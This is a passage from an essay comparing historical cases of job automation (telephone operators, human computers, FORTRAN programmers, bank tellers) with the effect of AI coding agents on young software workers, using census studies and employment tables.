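Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow the women who already had these jobs from one census to the next to find out what happened to them. Most women changed their surnames when they married, which made them difficult to trace, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared them with neighbours of similar age and background who had other jobs.

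Ten years later, operators in cities that kept manual service were about 25 percentage points more likely than these neighbours to be telephone operators, compared with 16 points in cities that switched. The switch hurt operators over 25 most, making them about 7 points less likely to have any job. Former operators of all ages who were still working were in occupations that paid 5 to 6 per cent less than those they would have had without the switch.

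Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate did not change, because other occupations grew by about as much as telephone work shrank. The table shows the occupations with statistically detectable changes.

| Occupation | Change in share of working women aged 16–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
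| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |

Secretarial work paid about as well as telephone work, but restaurant work paid less. Women aged 16 to 20 mostly went into restaurants, while those aged 21 to 25 more often found office jobs.

The finding that young women's overall employment did not change is uncertain. The best estimate is almost exactly zero, but its margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points. The lost operator jobs equalled only 0.66 per cent of all women in the age group, so the data can't firmly rule out that most of the lost jobs led to unemployment. The wage data are also too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

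Most of the additional secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that a doctor who had wanted a stenographer to take patients' notes could find one once the telephone company stopped competing for the same young women. The new jobs did not come from cheaper telephone calls, because AT&T kept its savings and often used the cost of the new equipment to justify higher charges. The demand formula for software leaves out this kind of job growth, because it covers only people who make the product that became cheaper.

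Such growth depends on a healthy economy. Where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after the switch to dial telephones. If today's low rate of hiring continues, graduates who can't get programming jobs will find it harder to move into other work.

### Why beginners seem to lose more today

AI seems to have had the reverse effect, hurting beginners and sparing experienced staff. One reason is the speed of the change within each workplace. When a city switched to dial, the telephone company immediately had too many operators. A software company that adopts a coding agent can shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, as Raymond and Dillon found with Copilot.

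The two patterns are also more alike than they seem. The next table, calculated from census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross report, divides telephone industry operators into young, white, American-born women and everyone else.

| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women aged 16–25 | 92,200 | 107,800 | 42,500 |
| Everyone else | 42,400 | 74,300 | 110,300 |
| All operators | 134,600 | 182,000 | 152,700 |

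Between 1930 and 1940, the number of young operators fell by 61 per cent, while the number of other operators rose by 48 per cent. Companies preferred experienced women for long-distance and emergency calls, which still needed operators and were harder to handle. The Depression probably also made people hold on to their jobs. Beginners have lost jobs in software in a similar way. The method Brynjolfsson and colleagues used would have shown a relative decline among young operators far larger than the 19 per cent they reported.

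Young women in the 1930s fared better because they found other work. The evidence on whether today's graduates are doing the same is mixed. Fairlie and Wu's unemployment figures resemble the telephone result, but the Census study of degrees found that initial earnings had fallen in the most exposed majors. Those graduates are also just starting their careers, whereas the telephone study includes cities up to two decades after they switched, so it gives a lot of weight to the period after the labour market had adjusted.

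### Human computers

Until the middle of the 20th century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, usually with a mechanical desk calculator. Many were women, and some had mathematics degrees. They worked for observatories, engineering laboratories and armies. The Mathematical Tables Project, a US government programme that began in New York in 1938, employed about 450 of them at its peak.

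The US Army needed human computers to calculate the paths of artillery shells. According to Martin Weik's 1961 history *The ENIAC Story*, a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to calculate one 60-second path. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the Army unveiled in 1946, took 30 seconds. A firing table for one type of gun needed about 3,000 such calculations, which would have taken one person with a desk calculator 30 years of full-time work. ENIAC could do the arithmetic in 25 hours, plus the time people needed to set it up.

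Demand for calculation then grew enormously, as scientists took on problems like weather forecasting that had been impractical by hand. But the machine did almost all of the work, and with 2,400 times as much output per hour, no realistic growth in demand could have kept people doing arithmetic. By about 1970 the job of human computer had largely disappeared.

Some human computers became programmers. The historian Jennifer Light's 1999 article *When Computers Were Women* describes how the Army, which had nearly 200 women working on its wartime calculations, chose six of them to program ENIAC. Margot Lee Shetterly's *Hidden Figures* tells how Dorothy Vaughan, who supervised a group of Black women computers at what became a NASA laboratory, taught herself the programming language FORTRAN and joined the laboratory's new computing division.

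These careers are good evidence that understanding the calculations helped people program them. But six out of nearly 200 is only about 3 per cent, which makes them weak evidence of what usually happened. Historians know much less about the rest, many of whom may have left paid work after the war in any case. The people and institutions that used the calculations gained most clearly. For a young woman who was good at mathematics in 1955, programming was probably a better career than calculating by hand had been, if she could get a job in it.

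### Programmers after compilers

Optimists about programming jobs often cite compilers, which translate a language people can read into the machine code a computer runs. Early programmers had to write machine instructions, or short codes for them, one at a time. Compilers took over much of this routine work, and people at the time called this "automatic programming". In its 1954 proposal for FORTRAN, IBM predicted that the language would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

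FORTRAN came out in April 1957. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, a paper from that year by John Backus and colleagues at IBM, describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours. The compiler turned its 47 statements into about 1,000 machine instructions. The programmer thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, or six times as long if each day was eight hours. This is a single example chosen by the inventors, but other users also seem to have found FORTRAN worthwhile. Backus later recalled that in April 1958, more than half of 26 computer centres in a survey were using it for most of their problems.

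If FORTRAN had cut the labour for every program to a sixth of what it had been, demand for programs would have had to grow sixfold to keep the same number of programmers employed. It grew far more than that. American organisations had a few hundred computers in the mid-1950s and more than 20,000 a decade later. The US Census Bureau's 2016 report *Occupations in Information Technology* counts about 450,000 people in these occupations in 1970 and 4.6 million in 2014.

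The number of programmers grew after FORTRAN partly because coding became cheaper, but also because computers became much cheaper and more powerful. Businesses bought them to handle payrolls, bank accounts and airline reservations. Personal computers, the internet and smartphones later created demand for new kinds of software. If computers had stayed as expensive as they were in 1957, FORTRAN might well have reduced the number of programmers.

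The growth also depended on how much work compilers left to people. Programmers still had to decide exactly what a program should do, break the problem into steps and find mistakes in the logic, and this work needed more people. By 1968, software projects were so often late and faulty that experts at a NATO conference in Germany discussed a "software crisis".

Experienced programmers could learn FORTRAN quickly, although Backus remembered that some resented it because they saw themselves as a priesthood with secret skills. It also let scientists and engineers write simple programs without learning machine code. This fits Autor and Thompson's theory that automating a job's expert tasks lets more people do it. Pay might have fallen as a result if demand for programmers had not grown so fast.

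Coding agents take over much more of a programmer's job than compilers did. A compiler needs a precise program, while an agent can start with a vague request, choose a design, write the code and test it. But people still have to check much of what agents produce, which programmers rarely have to do with a compiler's output.

Not every kind of programming job kept growing after compilers arrived. The official US count of "computer programmers", who mostly turn other people's designs into code, fell from about 585,000 in 2000 to about 121,000 in 2024. Some were just retitled as software developers, and companies moved other jobs abroad. Still, the history of compilers is more encouraging for people who design software than for those who mainly write it to order.

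### Bank tellers

Cash machines are another common example of automation that did not destroy jobs. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015).

Bessen explains that cash machines made a bank branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches to win customers. In the average urban market, the number of tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more dealing with small businesses and selling financial products, tasks that machines could not do as well.

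These figures are less encouraging than the usual account. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20 and 1.43 times as many branches, the number of urban tellers would have fallen by about 7 per cent (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93), so new branches made up for most of the loss but not all of it. Banks also had reasons to open branches that were unrelated to cash machines. In 1994, for example, Congress removed most limits on banks operating in several states.

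The job had also almost stopped growing. There were just under 300,000 tellers in 1970, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, so their number grew by about 3.5 per cent a year until 1985, then by only 0.3 per cent a year until 2002. Total American employment rose by about 27 per cent between 1985 and 2002. The tellers' slowdown looks similar to the recent one that Crane and Soto found among coders.

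Then the number of tellers fell sharply. The table shows how many there were in three years, and how many the official forecasters expected ten years later. The figures come from two editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, one of them from the late 2000s, and from the bureau's projections for 2010 to 2020.

| Year | Tellers | Forecast for ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 608,000 | 689,000 |
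| 2010 | 560,000 | 567,300 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 294,500 |

The forecasters in the late 2000s knew about online banking and expected it to reduce the need for tellers "in the long run". They still predicted that the number of tellers would grow by 13 per cent, because banks were opening branches in supermarkets and shopping malls. By 2025 there were 44 per cent fewer tellers than in 2006.

David Oks, an essayist quoted in Fortune (2026), blames smartphones for the loss of bank teller jobs, arguing that "it is paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers". Cash machines did part of a teller's job within a system built around branches, but customers who can deposit cheques by phone have little need for a branch. A law Congress passed in 2003 had cleared the way for such deposits, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*.

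Oks's distinction is useful but too neat, because ordinary task automation and the move to phones have both reduced the number of tellers. Brookings also reports that the United States had slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007, so the early job losses came from fewer tellers per branch. The 2008 recession probably contributed as well. The number of branches has since fallen, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects further job losses from video kiosks and from machines that can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit money.

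Automation made banking more convenient for customers and lowered banks' costs. The remaining tellers' median pay also rose, from about 73 per cent of the national median in 2006 to 84 per cent in 2025. Autor and Thompson would expect this when machines take over the easier tasks, although some of the rise may reflect the unusually large raises that low-paid workers in general got after the pandemic. Better pay in the remaining jobs is little help to people looking for their first job. The bureau still expects 26,800 openings a year, but all of them are to replace people who leave.

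### Speed, breadth and the next job

The next table compares how fast each technology spread, how much of the job it took over and where people went instead.

| Occupation | Time for the technology to spread | Work it took over | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | About 40 years | Nearly all of it | Factory work, badly paid at first |
| Telephone operators | Minutes in a small city, about 60 years nationally | Connecting local calls | Offices and restaurants |
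| Human computers | About 25 years | Nearly all of it | Programming, at least for some |
| Machine-code programmers | A few years | Translation into machine code | Programming in new languages |
| Bank tellers | Over 40 years | Handling cash, then most routine banking | Sales and customer service |

AI is spreading through software companies faster than most of these technologies did. Mechanical switches existed in the 1880s, but AT&T took nearly a century to automate its network (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). On GitHub, the share of pull requests that involve AI agents more than tripled in one year.

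In their later paper, Feigenbaum and Gross took comfort in the idea that modern automation would be slower than a city's switch to dial telephones, giving future workers time to choose a different education. That was reasonable before coding agents existed. But a student who chose computer science in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, had no warning and graduated into a changed job market in 2026.

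The range of jobs that a technology can do matters even more. Dial telephones eliminated up to 2 per cent of young women's jobs in a city, but mechanical switches could not do other work such as typing or serving meals, so almost all other jobs remained open to the women they displaced. By contrast, more than half of the young workers in the ADP payroll records were in the occupations more exposed to AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A computing graduate who leaves programming may turn to accounting, financial analysis or customer service, but AI can do much of that work too. Teaching and skilled manual work are safer for the moment.

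Most earlier workers who changed occupation also had a long time before their new one was automated. A woman who became a typist instead of a telephone operator in 1930 could work until retirement before word processors transformed typing. Someone who moved from calculating to programming in 1950 could retire before coding agents existed. A graduate who now specialises in checking AI-written code can't count on that work lasting 40 years.

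### The problem with remembered cases

Fortune lists several reassuring examples of earlier automation. Word processors moved clerical workers into coordination and communication, spreadsheets expanded accounting departments, and American shops employ about as many people as they did before online shopping. All of these occupations survived, but typesetting, telegraph operation and lift attendance largely disappeared, so the impression such a list gives depends on which occupations it includes.

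Selection bias can also make automation look worse than it was. Handloom weavers are famous because there were many of them and their poverty became a political issue. Historians have fewer petitions and parliamentary inquiries to study from occupations that adjusted without much trouble.

A single case can support opposite conclusions depending on when the data end. In 2011 President Barack Obama cited cash machines as an example of businesses managing with fewer workers. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) used Bessen's data to show that the number of tellers had held steady or risen slightly as the machines spread. A decade later, Oks could use the same occupation as a warning. Similarly, data on programmers from 1957 to 2022 can't show how automatic programming will eventually affect their jobs.

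A better method is to start with a complete list of occupations and see what became of them. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) did this with the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 American census. It found only one, lift operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation. Using the full list avoids cherry-picking, but counting only the occupations that disappeared leaves out those that shrank, such as tellers and telephone operators, most of whose jobs have gone or are going. The count also doesn't show whether the people who lost their jobs found equally good ones.

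Researchers could improve on this by choosing all the occupations that looked easy to automate at a given date, before anyone knew the outcome, and following both the people in them and the next generation. The telephone study does this thoroughly for one occupation. Unlike hand-picked examples, 50 such studies would show how common each outcome is.

### What recurs and what depends on the case

In all five cases, people who bought the product or owned the machines were more likely to gain than people who sold the skill, except that AT&T's customers often paid more. Where part of the old job survived, employers tended to keep experienced people for it, as telephone companies did. Where employment held up, something besides the machine also contributed, such as new bank branches or cheaper computers. Automation often leads to more work, but how much depends on what else is happening in the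 economy.

The harm to workers varied much more. Weavers lost most of their pay before they lost their jobs, while older telephone operators lost their jobs at once. The next generation of young women mostly avoided this harm because offices and restaurants were hiring. Their experience is encouraging for mathematics and computing graduates only if employers want more people for other work that AI won't soon be able to do.

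A good decade for skilled workers did not guarantee another. Weavers in the 1790s and bank tellers in 2006 both had reason to feel secure, and official forecasters even expected the number of teller jobs to grow. So although a recovery in developer job postings is good news for people looking for work in 2026, it is weak evidence about the jobs they will have in 2040.
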